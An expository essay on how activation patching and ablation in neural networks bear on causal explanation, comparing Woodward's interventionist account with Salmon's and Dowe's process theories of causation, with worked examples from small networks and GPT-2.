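# Causal Interventions as a Test of Explanation in Neural Networks: Interventionist and Process Accounts

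## What does it mean to intervene on a neural network, and what is in dispute?

A causal intervention on a neural network is an experiment in which a researcher changes an intermediate value in the network's computation, lets the rest of the computation run, and observes the output. Such experiments are a central tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain the behaviour of trained networks by finding the internal parts and operations responsible for it. They resemble older experiments in which neuroscientists silence a brain region and observe what the animal can no longer do. In both cases, if changing a part changes the behaviour, the researcher has learned that the behaviour depends on that part. It is harder to say whether she has also learned why the behaviour occurs, and the answer depends partly on what one takes a cause to be.

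### What a network computes

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. Its smallest unit, the neuron, takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(n) = max(0, n), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons come in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next, until the last layer gives the output. Training fixes the weights, and after that only the activations vary from one input to another.

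Two neurons will do as an illustration. They come from a small network in Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. Both neurons take the inputs x₁ and x₂, the first with weights 1 and −1, the second with weights −1 and 1:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)  and  h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Inputs of 1 and 0 give activations of 1 and 0, and inputs of 0 and 1 give activations of 0 and 1. If the inputs are equal, both activations are 0, so the two activations together show whether the inputs differ, which neither shows alone. Intervening on h₁ means replacing the value its formula gives with a chosen number, while leaving every later formula unchanged. If the inputs are 1 and 0 and we set h₁ to 0, the later layers receive 0 and 0, as they would if the inputs were equal.

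Language models need a few more words. Nearly all of them are transformers, a design that cuts text into tokens (whole words or parts of words) and turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The model carries one such vector for each token position through all its layers, and this running vector is the residual stream. Two sorts of component contribute to it. An attention head takes information from the stream at some positions and adds a result to the stream at another. An MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron, a block of ordinary neurons) works on each position separately and adds its result too. For one layer with H heads,

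r_after = r_before + a₁ + a₂ + … + a_H + m

where each a is the output of a head and m is the output of the MLP layer. The stream is therefore a running sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier components have added, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) put it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Whatever a component adds stays there unless a later one cancels it by adding its negative. At the end the model converts the vector at the last position into one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. That score is the token's logit, and the token with the highest logit is the model's likeliest next word.

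### One swapped activation

Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, describe the basic experiment, called activation patching, with two prompts and three runs. The researcher first runs the model on "The capital of France is", gets "Paris", and saves the activations. She then runs it on "The capital of Germany is" and gets "Berlin". In the third run she gives the Germany prompt again, but overwrites one chosen component's activation with the one saved from the France run. If the model now answers "Paris", that component looks important. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), the effect is typically partial, and the patched output falls somewhere between the outputs of the two ordinary runs.

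Ablation is a blunter method that removes the component's contribution. The researcher keeps the France prompt but sets the component's activation to zero, to an average, or to a value from an unrelated input, then checks whether the model still outputs "Paris".

Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, ran an experiment of this sort on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They combined 15 sentence templates with 15 countries to make 225 prompts. For each head in turn, they replaced the output that reached the end of the last layer with its average over the prompts, which obscures the country's identity, and measured how far the logit of the correct capital fell. Two of the 144 heads stood out, head 8 in layer 9 (L9H8) and head 0 in layer 10 (L10H0), counting from zero.

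The interventions picked out both heads but did not reveal a difference between them that Lv and colleagues found by other means. Both heads place most of their attention on the country's name and copy it to the end of the sentence. But the weights of L9H8 can also turn a country into its capital, at least for some countries, even when the input is only the vector for the country's name. The weights of L10H0 cannot, and that head is active across many unrelated tasks, so the researchers liken it to an amplifier.

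### Four claims that are easy to run together

Suppose someone patches L9H8 with its France activation and the answer moves from "Berlin" towards "Paris". At least four claims are then in the air:

1. The head carries information about which country the prompt names.
2. The head makes a difference to the output.
3. The head took part in producing this particular output.
4. Citing the head explains why the network answers as it does.

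A sentence such as "L9H8 retrieves the capital" suggests all of them at once.

The easiest claim to establish is that a component carries information. Researchers often test this without any intervention, by training a small classifier, called a probe, to read some fact off the activations. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument could recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond uses the word. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which concerns whether models' explanations of their own answers depend on the cue that actually influenced those answers, contains a practical version of this warning. The cue's tokens are in the prompt, so a probe can find them early in the network whether or not anything later depends on them. A successful patch does establish that the head carries information, in a thin sense,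 because the swap could have no effect unless the two activations differed. A successful ablation doesn't establish even that, because zeroing a component may ruin the answer even if its activation is the same on every prompt and so carries no information about France.

The patch is direct evidence of difference-making, the relation in which the effect would have been different had the cause been different. How broad a claim it supports is a separate question. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, give the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If replacing the activations at some layer changes how often the model refuses, this shows only that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested. The researcher may not have found the refusal mechanism, and the result may not hold for the next jailbreak, a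 prompt designed to get round refusals.

Production is the relation in which a cause brings about its effect through a connected series of actual steps, and it doesn't always coincide with difference-making. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) borrows a case from the philosopher Ned Hall in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and either rock is enough to break it. If Suzy's rock arrives first, her throw breaks the bottle, even though the bottle would have broken without it. Transformers contain heads that act like Billy, doing little until a researcher ablates an earlier head. An ablation that leaves the output unchanged is therefore weak evidence that the component was idle. Conversely, patching the France activation into a run on the Germany prompt can show that the activation can steer that run, but not that it produced the output in the original France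 run, where another component may have produced the output first or cancelled the activation's contribution.

A patch can change a model's answer without explaining how the model produced it. An extreme example is replacing the vector for the token "Germany" with the vector for "France" before the first layer, in a prompt that asks for the country's capital. If each name is a single token, the patched run is identical to the France run, so the model must answer "Paris". The vector carries information about the country, makes a difference to the answer, and on any sensible view is involved in producing it. But the patch is equivalent to retyping the prompt, so it doesn't show how the model gets from countries to capitals. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe a less artificial version of this problem as the gap between causal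 relevance and causal role. In one of their examples, suddenly silencing a certain song region in zebra finches impairs singing at once, but singing recovers after a permanent lesion to the same region. The sudden silencing also disturbed downstream circuits, so the immediate loss of song was a poor guide to what the region itself contributes.

Researchers disagree about how far down this list an intervention takes them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits patching with "definitive causal claims" and treats it as a route to rigorous causal proof. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, tells readers to conclude that the activation was causally sufficient in that context if the output shifts, and that the relevant information was elsewhere if nothing changes. The second conclusion looks too strong, because the head may well carry the information but be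 outweighed by other components that still carry "Germany".

Joshi and colleagues are much more guarded. They sort claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, which has correlations on the bottom rung, the effects of interventions on the middle rung, and questions about what would have happened in a single case on the top rung. Hu and colleagues distinguish information that is merely present from information that the network uses, and then causal relevance from causal role. These distinctions overlap with the four claims, but neither scheme separates production from difference-making. Pearl's top rung concerns single cases, but its questions are still about what would have happened otherwise, and by that test the rock that broke the bottle in the two-rocks case does not count as a cause.

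### Full access is not yet an explanation

Neural networks are unusually well suited to testing ideas about causation and explanation. Geiger and colleagues begin by asking readers to imagine that scientists could record any activity in a brain at any level of detail and alter it with unlimited precision. Researchers can do roughly this with artificial networks, limited only by computing power. They can read every activation, set it to any number, and run the same prompt again with nothing else changed, which no neuroscientist can do with a living animal. Mueller calls networks complete causal graphs, meaning that the known calculation accounts for every step from input to output. The usual obstacles to learning how a system works, such as hidden variables, noisy instruments, and ethical limits on experiments, are mostly absent.

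Full access to a network's weights doesn't by itself explain how the network works. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that after training its makers have every weight and elementary operation. If asked how it tells a cat from a dog, they could do little more than point to the weights. Interpretability has progressed since then, and the work on capitals is a modest example. But Lv and colleagues had the weights of GPT-2 small from the start and still needed experiments to find out which of the 144 heads to look at. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares a network's parameters to a compiled computer program, in which every instruction is visible but someone still has to work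 out what the program does.

The two neurons above are a small example of this. Their weights are 1, −1, −1 and 1, which determine everything the neurons do. Saying that the pair registers whether the inputs differ adds nothing to the arithmetic, but it is the description that someone trying to understand the network wants. A reader can see it at a glance from four weights, but not from the 117 million in GPT-2 small. Millière and Buckner make the general point that one could in principle write out a language model as a single enormous function, but the result would be useless for explaining what the model does in a particular context.

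The enormous function could be considered a good explanation that is just too long for human readers, since anyone can answer a what-if question about the output by changing a value and running the calculation again. If explaining only required having such answers available, the weights would already explain everything, and interpretability would be a matter of presentation. But the weights don't determine which values to group together and treat as a part. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that there is a single correct way to divide a network up, and think that the best division depends on what the researcher wants to understand or control. If so, researchers can't settle the choice by reading and setting values unless they already have some view of what an explanation is for.

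The interventionist account, which the philosopher James Woodward did most to develop, holds that X causes Y if some suitable manipulation of X would change Y. It gives a standard for judging when a patch or an ablation is a suitable manipulation and which what-if questions the result answers. The process account, associated with Wesley Salmon and Phil Dowe, holds that something must actually pass from cause to effect, such as a mark or a conserved quantity. It focuses on a single run of the network and on what, if anything, travels through it from "France" to "Paris".

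## What does the interventionist account say causes and explanations are?

A falling barometer is a good sign that a storm is coming, but pushing the needle down won't start one. Low air pressure moves the needle and brings the storm, so changing the pressure would change both. Woodward (2003), in *Making Things Happen*, bases his account of causation on this contrast. He defines a cause as something one could in principle use to change its effect, so the barometer reading is not a cause of the storm.

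### Seeing a value and setting it

Judea Pearl's notation makes the contrast exact. Pearl describes a system with a structural causal model, which is a list of equations, one for each variable:

Xᵢ = Fᵢ(Paᵢ, Uᵢ)

Paᵢ stands for the direct causes of Xᵢ that the model includes (its "parents"), and Uᵢ for everything the model leaves out. Each equation represents a separate mechanism, and the modeller assumes that something could disrupt one mechanism without changing the others. Let Z be the air pressure, X the barometer reading and Y the storm. Z appears in the equations for both X and Y, but neither X nor Y appears in the other's equation.

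To intervene on X, one deletes its equation, writes X = x₀ in its place and leaves every other equation alone. Pearl's symbol for this is do(X = x₀). Woodward explains the difference it makes in a survey of such theories, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*. When X and Y share a cause and X does not cause Y,

P(Y | X = x₀) ≠ P(Y), but P(Y | do(X = x₀)) = P(Y)

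A low barometer reading is evidence of low pressure, so it raises the probability of a storm. If someone has set the reading by hand, it is no longer evidence about the pressure, and the probability of a storm does not change.

A neural network already comes as a list of equations, with no leftover U terms once the input is fixed. Here is a very small one, with input x, internal neurons h and k, and output y:

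h = ReLU(2x),  k = h,  y = 3h + 0k

If x is 1, then h and k are both 2 and y is 6. The output is three times k on every input, so someone who only recorded activations could predict y perfectly from k. But setting k to 0 leaves y at 6, because h is still 2 and k has a weight of zero. Setting h to 0 makes both k and y 0. So h causes y, while k is only correlated with it, just as a barometer reading is correlated with the weather but air pressure affects it.

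More recordings of ordinary runs would not have identified the true equation, because h and k are always equal in those runs, so y = 3k and y = 2h + k fit them just as well. The equations give different results only when h and k differ. If k is changed to 0 while h stays at 2, y = 3k gives 0, y = 2h + k gives 4, and the network gives 6. The Stanford entry illustrates the same point with a pair of linear equations. Substituting one into the other yields a new pair with exactly the same correlations but a different causal structure, and only an intervention can distinguish the two pairs.

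### What makes a manipulation an intervention

Pearl's do(X = x₀) is a stipulation about equations, so it leaves out how X gets its new value, which matters a great deal in an actual experiment. Before Woodward, the philosophers Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed that A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. But suppose an experimenter looks at the air pressure and freely chooses to set the barometer needle to match. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, her settings will then be correlated with storms, even though the needle doesn't cause them.

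Woodward therefore puts conditions on the process that does the changing. Call it I: a hand on the needle, say, or a line of code that overwrites an activation. Gebharter and Schurz, in *How Occam's Razor Provides a Neat Definition of Direct Causation*, reproduce his four conditions for I to be an intervention variable for X with respect to Y:

1. I causes X. Otherwise nothing has happened to X that could test anything.
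2. I acts as a switch. For certain values of I, X stops depending on its other causes and depends only on I. If the air pressure could still move the needle, the reading would remain evidence about the pressure.
3. Any directed path from I to Y goes through X. This excludes a drug trial in which patients recover because someone has given them a pill, whatever the pill contains.
4. I is statistically independent of any variable that causes Y along a path that does not go through X. This excludes the experimenter who sets the needle after checking the air pressure.

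An intervention on X then occurs when I takes one of the values that put X under its sole control.

A manipulation like the one in the drug trial is a fat-handed intervention because it affects the outcome by some route other than the variable it was meant to change. In *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, Hitchcock and Woodward (2003) give the example of someone who wants to know how water affects a plant's height but delivers the water with a high-pressure hose, and so may end up measuring the damage done by the hose.

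Woodward's conditions are more lenient than Pearl's in one respect. Gebharter and Schurz note that Woodward lets an intervention on X directly change other things, as long as none of them leads to Y by a route that avoids X. An experimenter who scratches the barometer's case while moving the needle can still test whether the needle affects the weather, because scratches don't. The same manipulation of X may therefore be a proper test for one effect but a fat-handed one for another.

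### Total, direct and contributing causes

Woodward uses interventions to define causes, though he needs more than one definition. X is a total cause of Y if at least one intervention on X changes Y or the probabilities of Y's values. In the small network, moving x from −1 to −2 leaves the output at 0, because ReLU turns both into zero. But moving x from −1 to 1 raises the output to 6, so x is a total cause of y.

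Total causation misses influences that cancel each other out. A standard example in philosophy is a contraceptive pill that raises the risk of blood clots through a chemical it puts in the blood, but lowers that risk by preventing pregnancy, which also causes clots. If the two influences balanced exactly, handing out pills would leave the number of clots unchanged, but it would be strange to conclude that the pill has nothing to do with clots.

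The same thing happens in the small network if we change its last weight from 0 to −3, so that y = 3h − 3k. Since k copies h, the output is 0 whatever value h takes, so h is not a total cause of y. But if x is 1 and we hold k at 2 by a separate intervention, setting h to 0 lowers the output from 0 to −6. This makes h a direct cause of y under Woodward's definition, which Gebharter and Schurz also quote: X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if some possible intervention on X changes Y while all other variables in the set stay fixed at some value.

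The contraceptive pill example needs a further definition, because the pill affects the risk of clots only through intermediate steps, and holding all of them fixed would block its effect. X is a contributing cause of Y if a chain of direct causes leads from X to Y, and some intervention on X changes Y while everything off that chain stays fixed. The pill raises the risk of clots through the blood chemical when pregnancy is held fixed, and lowers it by preventing pregnancies when the chemical is held fixed. It is therefore a contributing cause along both routes, even if its total effect is zero.

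These definitions affect how to interpret an ablation. A researcher who zeroes a component and lets everything downstream recompute is testing for total causation. If the output doesn't change, the component may still be a direct cause, with something later in the residual stream canceling its effect. The size of the effect also depends on the circumstances. In the original network, setting h to 0 lowers the output by 6 when x is 1 but doesn't change it when x is −1, because h is already 0.

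Whether a cause is direct also depends on which variables the researcher lists. In the original network, x is not a direct cause of y, because changing x does not change y once h and k are fixed. If h and k are left out of the description, x becomes a direct cause of y. These definitions all concern general relations between variables. Determining what caused what on a particular occasion, as with Suzy's and Billy's rocks, requires a separate definition of actual causation.

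### From causes to explanations

In Carl Hempel's older theory, to explain an event was to show that it followed from a law of nature together with the facts of the case. Hitchcock and Woodward's explanations also derive a result from some facts (X₁ = x₁, and so on) and a generalisation, Y = g(X₁, …, Xₙ), but they require the generalisation to be invariant rather than a law. A generalisation is invariant if it would continue to hold under at least some testing interventions, which are interventions on its variables for which it predicts a different value of Y.

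Their example is a formula for the height of a particular plant, given the water X₁ and the fertiliser X₂ that it receives:

Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U

The formula explains the plant's height if a little more water really would have made the plant taller by about a₁ times the extra amount. We can then use it to answer what-if questions about how the height would have differed under other conditions. The formula can do this even though it is not a law of nature. It may not hold for other plants, and it would stop holding for this one in a flood. In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, Woodward (2000) defends this view of explanation as a better fit for fields such as biology and economics, whose generalisations usually have exceptions or hold only for certain places and times.

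The small network shows the difference between invariance and mere regularity. The formula y = 3k has no exceptions on ordinary inputs, but it explains nothing. With x at 1 and k set to 0, the formula predicts an output of 0, but the network gives 6. With k set to 5, the formula predicts 15, and the network still gives 6. The formula y = 3h still holds when h is changed in the same way.

Hitchcock and Woodward argue that an explanatory generalisation has to hold when interventions change the variables it cites as explaining the outcome. Holding under changes in background conditions, such as the price of tea in China, is not enough, because any true generalisation holds under countless such changes. So y = 3k is not explanatory merely because it holds for every value of x. By the same standard, a probe does not explain anything about the model's answers merely because it works on every prompt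 anyone tries.

### Depth as a matter of degree

According to Marcellesi (2012), in *Invariance and Explanatory Depth*, Woodward and Hitchcock count a generalisation as invariant if it holds under at least one conceptually possible testing intervention. Above that minimum, invariance comes in degrees, and the more interventions a generalisation holds under, the deeper the explanations it supports.

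Three descriptions of the small network illustrate this. The formula y = 6x gives the right output when x is zero or more, so it explains why an input of 1 produces 6. It is wrong for negative inputs: at x = −1 it gives −6, but the network outputs 0. The formula y = 6·max(0, x) is right for those inputs too, which makes it a deeper explanation. If we call the two weights that matter w and v, the formula becomes y = v·max(0, wx). This holds whether the weights are positive or negative, and we can also use it to work out what the output would have been if training had ended with different weights.

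Hitchcock and Woodward suggest that perhaps the most fundamental improvement is this last kind, in which something previously taken for granted becomes an explicit variable. Their example is Galileo's law of falling bodies, which relates the height of a fall to the time it takes. The law fails on Mars and for falls from very great heights. Newton's laws cover those cases because they include the mass and radius of the planet.

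Depth can conflict with other virtues. A physiological theory of plant growth might be deeper than the formula with water and fertiliser but predict this plant's height less accurately. A generalisation can also succeed across a wide range and still not explain, if its successes are scattered. Hitchcock and Woodward describe a doctored version of Galileo's law that gives correct answers at a handful of chosen heights and wrong ones everywhere in between. They deny that it explains anything, and propose that an explanatory generalisation should hold for all values in some neighbourhood of the actual one. This is stricter than requiring it to survive one testing intervention. The difference matters for ablation studies, because an experiment that only sets an activation to zero tests one value, which may be far from the values the network normally uses.

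On this account, to know a cause of something is already to have an explanation of it. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, summarises the basic view as saying that causal information explains because it answers what-if questions. If an ablation shows that the model's preference for "Paris" would have been weaker without head L9H8, that fact already explains the preference, though only shallowly. So of the four claims that a successful patch seems to support, two must be true or false together, namely that the head makes a difference to the output and that citing it explains the answer. The remaining question is how many other what-if questions the researcher can answer.

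If the best explanation is the one that answers the most what-if questions, detailed descriptions will tend to beat simple ones. For a language model, the best explanation would seem to be the complete list of weights. Franklin-Hall argues that early versions of the account, including the one in Woodward's book, can show that explanations from higher-level sciences are not completely mistaken, but apparently cannot show that they are ever better than lower-level alternatives. Woodward has since proposed further standards for choosing among causal claims (stability, specificity and proportionality), which suggests that the quality of an explanation never depended only on how many what-if questions it answers.

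### Is the definition circular?

Woodward uses interventions to define causes, but his conditions for an intervention include the word "causes". Critics have long complained that theories of this kind are circular. Woodward admits that he cannot define causation in non-causal terms and doesn't try to, but he argues that the circularity is harmless. To find out whether X causes Y, an experimenter must know that the intervention I controls X and has no route to Y except through X. She need not already know whether X causes Y. As van der Galiën (2018) explains in *Making Things Happen*, a thesis on Woodward's book, the causal facts used in the test are always different from the one being tested. Otherwise, it would be hard to see how anyone could learn about causes by experiment.

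Similarly, a researcher can test whether h causes y in the small network without knowing that the weight from h to y is 3, but she has to know that her code overwrites h and does not directly change anything else that affects y.

The interventionist account's circularity does not make it empty, because it has implications that other theories contradict. If a gardener fails to water a plant and it dies, the interventionist account implies that the failure caused the death, because watering the plant would have saved it. According to a simple process account, which requires something like energy to pass from cause to effect, the failure did not cause the death.

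In *Comments on Woodward, "Making Things Happen"*, the philosopher Ned Hall (2006) grants that Woodward's circle is informative but thinks Woodward gave up too soon on saying what makes a structural equation true. Adapting an idea from the philosopher Tim Maudlin, Hall proposes that we take the complete physical state of the world at a given moment, change it locally, and work out how the altered state would evolve under the laws of physics. If the bottle would stay whole in the altered state where neither Suzy nor anyone else throws, then its breaking depends on her throw.

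Activation patching resembles this recipe quite closely, with the network's program in place of the laws of physics. Hall's question about what makes an equation true therefore has a clear answer for equations between activations, which is the program. But the philosophical objection remains, because Woodward's definition of "cause" contains the word "cause" whatever system it is applied to.

### Interventions that nobody can carry out

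The moon's gravity causes the tides, but nobody can change the moon's gravity to check. Even with better equipment, any physical process that could shift the moon, such as bringing another massive body near it, might well pull on the oceans too. There may be no physically possible intervention that changes the tides only through the moon.

Woodward replies that the intervention doesn't have to be physically possible. We only need to be able to work out, from Newton's well-supported theory, what would happen to the tides if the moon's pull alone were different. Physicists reason like this all the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability* mention the point impulse, a push concentrated into a single instant. Presumably no real force is like that, but the mathematics still gives sensible answers about what such a push would do.

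The reply works less well where we cannot even imagine a clean manipulation. Gebharter and Schurz mention uranium decay, which we can influence only by changing its probability, and pairs of entangled photons, which stop being entangled when someone tries to manipulate one of them. They limit their version of Woodward's definition to sets of variables for which suitable interventions exist. The Stanford entry discusses a variable whose values are "lizard", "kitten" and "raven". We have no coherent idea of what changing a raven into a kitten would involve, so it is unclear what it would mean to say that being a raven causes an animal to be black.

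This objection loses most of its force in a neural network. Pearl's setting operation, such as deleting the equation for h and writing h = 0, is an idealisation almost everywhere else. We can only imagine doing this to the pull of the moon, but researchers routinely do it to an activation by changing a line of code. They can then run the altered network to see what happens, without needing a theory to predict it.

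Researchers can easily set activations, but they usually care about something more abstract, such as which country the model represents as the subject of the prompt. According to the Stanford entry, a causal claim becomes unclear when there are several ways to manipulate the supposed cause and they have different effects. "Changing the country" inside a language model may well be such a case, because many different changes to the activations could count as doing it. Overwriting the whole output of L9H8 with its France activation replaces whatever information the head carries about the country, along with anything else it carries.

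## What does the process account say instead?

When someone throws a rock through a window, the rock carries momentum from their hand to the glass. On the process account, this transfer makes the throw a cause, whether or not the window would have broken anyway. Specifying what has to travel in every case of causation is hard. Bertrand Russell, Wesley Salmon and Phil Dowe gave different answers, and each later answer was meant to repair an earlier one.

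### Causal lines and marks

In 1913, Russell dismissed the law of causality as "a relic of a bygone age", but in *Human Knowledge* (1948) he found a use for something like it. Scientific laws hold only if nothing interferes, and nobody can list everything that might interfere, yet people still make successful predictions. Russell's explanation was that the world contains causal lines. A causal line is a series of events in which we can infer something about some of the events from others, whatever may be happening elsewhere. It is usually a series of events in the history of one thing, such as a table or a photon, that persists and changes gradually if at all. If two events lie on the same line, we may call the earlier one a cause of the later.

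*Causal Processes*, Dowe's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out Salmon's objections to Russell's account of causal lines. Russell defines causal lines by what people can infer, but most causal processes in the history of the universe took place when nobody was there to infer anything. People can also make inferences where there is no causal line. Two separate clouds of the same glowing gas emit the same spectral lines, so we can learn about one from the other, although neither affects the other.

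Salmon's other objection was that Russell's theory could not exclude a moving spot of light. Suppose a laser turns at one radian (about 57 degrees) per second and shines on a wall 400,000 kilometres away. The spot crosses the wall at about 400,000 kilometres per second, which is faster than light. This doesn't violate special relativity, because the light travels from the laser to the wall and nothing travels across the wall. But the spot keeps its shape and moves predictably, so it seems to qualify as a causal line. Philosophers call it a pseudo-process, and a moving shadow is another example.

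In *Scientific Explanation and the Causal Structure of the World* (1984), Salmon proposed a test to separate the two. A causal process can transmit a mark, which is a local change in one of its characteristics. Hitchcock (1995), in *Salmon on Explanatory Relevance*, gives the example of a baseball that stays scuffed after a pitcher rubs it with sandpaper. If we hold a filter in front of one section of the wall, the spot dims as it passes and then brightens again, so it does not transmit the mark.

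Salmon defines mark transmission more exactly. Suppose a process would keep a characteristic Q if nothing interacted with it, and a single local interaction at point A changes Q to Q*. The process transmits this mark to point B if it has Q* at B and at every stage in between, without further interactions. The last condition excludes the case where someone runs along the wall holding the filter in front of the spot.

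For Salmon, two processes interact if they cross and each comes away with a lasting change that it would not otherwise have had. Colliding cars interact because both leave with bent fenders, but crossing light beams don't, because each continues past the crossing unchanged.

The mark test excludes some causal processes and admits some processes that are not causal. A sound wave is plainly a causal process, but it exists only through continual interactions in the air, so it cannot carry a mark without further interactions. Some shadows, which are not causal processes, pass the test. In one of Dowe's examples, the edge of the Sydney Opera House's early-morning shadow is nearer to the Harbour Bridge than to the Opera House, then later crosses the midpoint and becomes nearer to the Opera House. The change happens at one place and lasts, so the shadow seems to have transmitted a mark. Salmon could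 have excluded characteristics such as being nearer to the Opera House, but he never said which characteristics should count.

### Conserved quantities

Dowe's remedy, which he first published in detail in 1992, was to let physics decide. A conserved quantity is one whose total never changes, such as mass-energy, momentum or electric charge. An object's world-line is its path through space and time. As Dowe explains in *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects*, the theory comes down to two propositions:

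1. A causal process is the world-line of an object that possesses a conserved quantity.
2. A causal interaction is an intersection of world-lines at which a conserved quantity is exchanged.

Suppose a cue ball with a mass of 0.17 kg rolls at 2 metres per second and hits an eight ball of the same mass head-on. If we ignore friction and lost energy, the cue ball stops and the eight ball moves off at 2 metres per second:

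0.17 × 2 + 0.17 × 0 = 0.17 × 0 + 0.17 × 2

The collision transfers momentum from one ball to the other without changing the total. Each ball's path is a causal process, and the collision is a causal interaction. A ball's shadow has a shape and a speed but no momentum or energy, so its path is only a pseudo-process. Being near the Harbour Bridge isn't a conserved quantity, so the Opera House's shadow is no longer a counterexample. Sound waves also count as causal processes, because Dowe doesn't require a process to be free of interactions. Neither proposition includes a claim about what would have happened otherwise.

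Salmon (1997), in *Causality and Explanation*, gave up marks and accepted a similar theory, but he thought a process must transmit a conserved quantity, not just possess it. To transmit the quantity, a process must keep a fixed amount of it between two points without any interaction that exchanges it along the way. His reason was again the spot of light. Each lit patch of wall has energy, so the whole succession of patches, treated as one object, always has energy, but only because the light source keeps supplying it.

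Dowe (1995), in *Causality and Conserved Quantities*, defended his simpler version by denying that the succession of patches is an object. He compared it to something that is first the coin in his pocket, then the red pen on his desk and then his watch, which he said is not an object either. Salmon answered that Dowe was relying on an unexplained notion of what makes something the same object over time. Salmon had heard that the body replaces all its cells every seven years. If so, his own cells had all been replaced about ten times, and he still considered his body the same one.

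Salmon's version also has an awkward result. A baseball in flight constantly exchanges momentum with the air, so strictly speaking its flight is a long series of short processes. Salmon accepted this, and allowed that for practical purposes we may treat the flight as one process. The distinction makes little practical difference for a baseball, but it could matter more in other cases, because it determines whether something that needs a fresh supply at every step can count as a single causal process.

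### Omissions and preventions

The gardener who didn't water his plant is a problem for every version of the theory, because nothing passes from him to the plant. Dowe accepts that the neglect is not, strictly speaking, a cause. He calls its relation to the plant's death quasi-causation, which he defines in terms of genuine causation. Bumping a pool table prevents a rolling ball from going into a pocket because the bump interacts with the ball's motion, which would otherwise have caused it to go in. An omission quasi-causes an effect if some process caused the effect and the omitted act would have prevented it by interacting with that process. The gardener's neglect fits this definition because drying out killed the plant and watering would have stopped the drying.

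Dowe thinks our intuitions about omissions are inconsistent, so he doesn't rest his case on intuition. Someone who knows about a planned terrorist attack and fails to report it seems to be one of its causes. But he doesn't seem to cause the death of some penguins by failing to hire a plane, fly to the Antarctic and intervene in a shark attack, even though acting would have prevented the deaths in both cases. Whether or not a theory counts omissions as causes, it has to explain away one of these intuitions.

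Dowe thinks the second task is easier. People rarely distinguish causation from quasi-causation, because the two are equally useful for explaining events and for planning, and because it is often hard to tell them apart. Holding someone's head under water kills her by preventing her from getting oxygen, so on Dowe's account it is quasi-causation, even though it looks like as clear a case of causing death as any.

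Some readers will take the drowning case as a refutation of the process account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Jonathan Schaffer argues that if quasi-causation has the same role as causation in explanation, decisions and inference, it has the better claim to be called causation. He also points out that Dowe's definition of quasi-causation depends on what a process would have caused, while the conserved quantity theory covers only causation in the actual world. This second criticism is serious for a theory of explanation. To explain the dead plant, Dowe has to say what watering would have done, which is the kind of what-if question the interventionist account begins with.

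### Which property matters?

Hitchcock objects that Salmon's 1984 theory doesn't identify which properties of a process matter to the outcome, and this objection would stand even if there were no omissions. Suppose a pool player's cue leaves a spot of blue chalk on the cue ball, which then knocks the eight ball into the corner pocket. Salmon's theory explains the result by describing the strike of the cue, the rolling cue ball, the collision and the rolling eight ball. This description leaves out that the cue ball's momentum mattered and its blue spot did not. The mark test doesn't distinguish the two, because the cue gave the ball both and the ball carried both to the collision.

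Salmon had used the same sort of example against Hempel's theory of explanation. A man who regularly takes his wife's contraceptive pills doesn't become pregnant, and this follows from a true generalisation about men who take the pills, but the pills are not the reason. As Hitchcock observes, the man and the pills also interact causally in many ways, so Salmon's own theory gives no reason to dismiss the pills as irrelevant.

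Conserved quantities seem to help, since momentum is one and blueness is not. Dowe adds that a fact about one conserved quantity is connected to a fact about another only if an interaction links the two quantities under a single law. If a rolling steel ball picks up an electric charge and then hits a second ball, the charge is irrelevant to the hit because no interaction links it to the momentum. But getting the same result for the chalk requires first restating "chalking the ball" in terms of conserved quantities, and Dowe admits in his encyclopedia entry that this is complicated and may not be possible. Chalk also has mass, so a strict restatement might give the blue spot a tiny share of the momentum.

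It is much easier to see that the spot is irrelevant by noticing that the eight ball would have gone in without it. Hitchcock doesn't conclude that relevance is this kind of dependence, since statistical relevance would usually give the same result. But he thinks a successful account of explanation must treat relevance as roughly similar to it. He sees some hope in Salmon's earlier idea that explanations have two tiers, one for statistical relevance and one for causal processes, though he thinks it needs more work. Without some such account of relevance, the process account can describe how an influence reached its effect, but can't identify which feature of the influence mattered.

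### Does the mark theory collapse into its rival?

Froeyman argues in *The Ontology of Causal Process Theories* that the mark theory is a counterfactual theory, meaning one that defines causes by what would have happened without them. Salmon calls a process causal because it can take part in causal interactions, so interactions must be the more basic notion, and marks only help people detect causal processes. But Salmon defines an interaction by what the two processes would have done if they had not met. When two billiard balls collide, for example, the collision is a causal interaction with their new directions as its effect because the balls would otherwise have kept their old directions. A counterfactual theorist gives the same reason for calling the collision a cause of the new directions. The philosopher Philip Kitcher had already described Salmon's theory as a counterfactual theory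 with some extra machinery.

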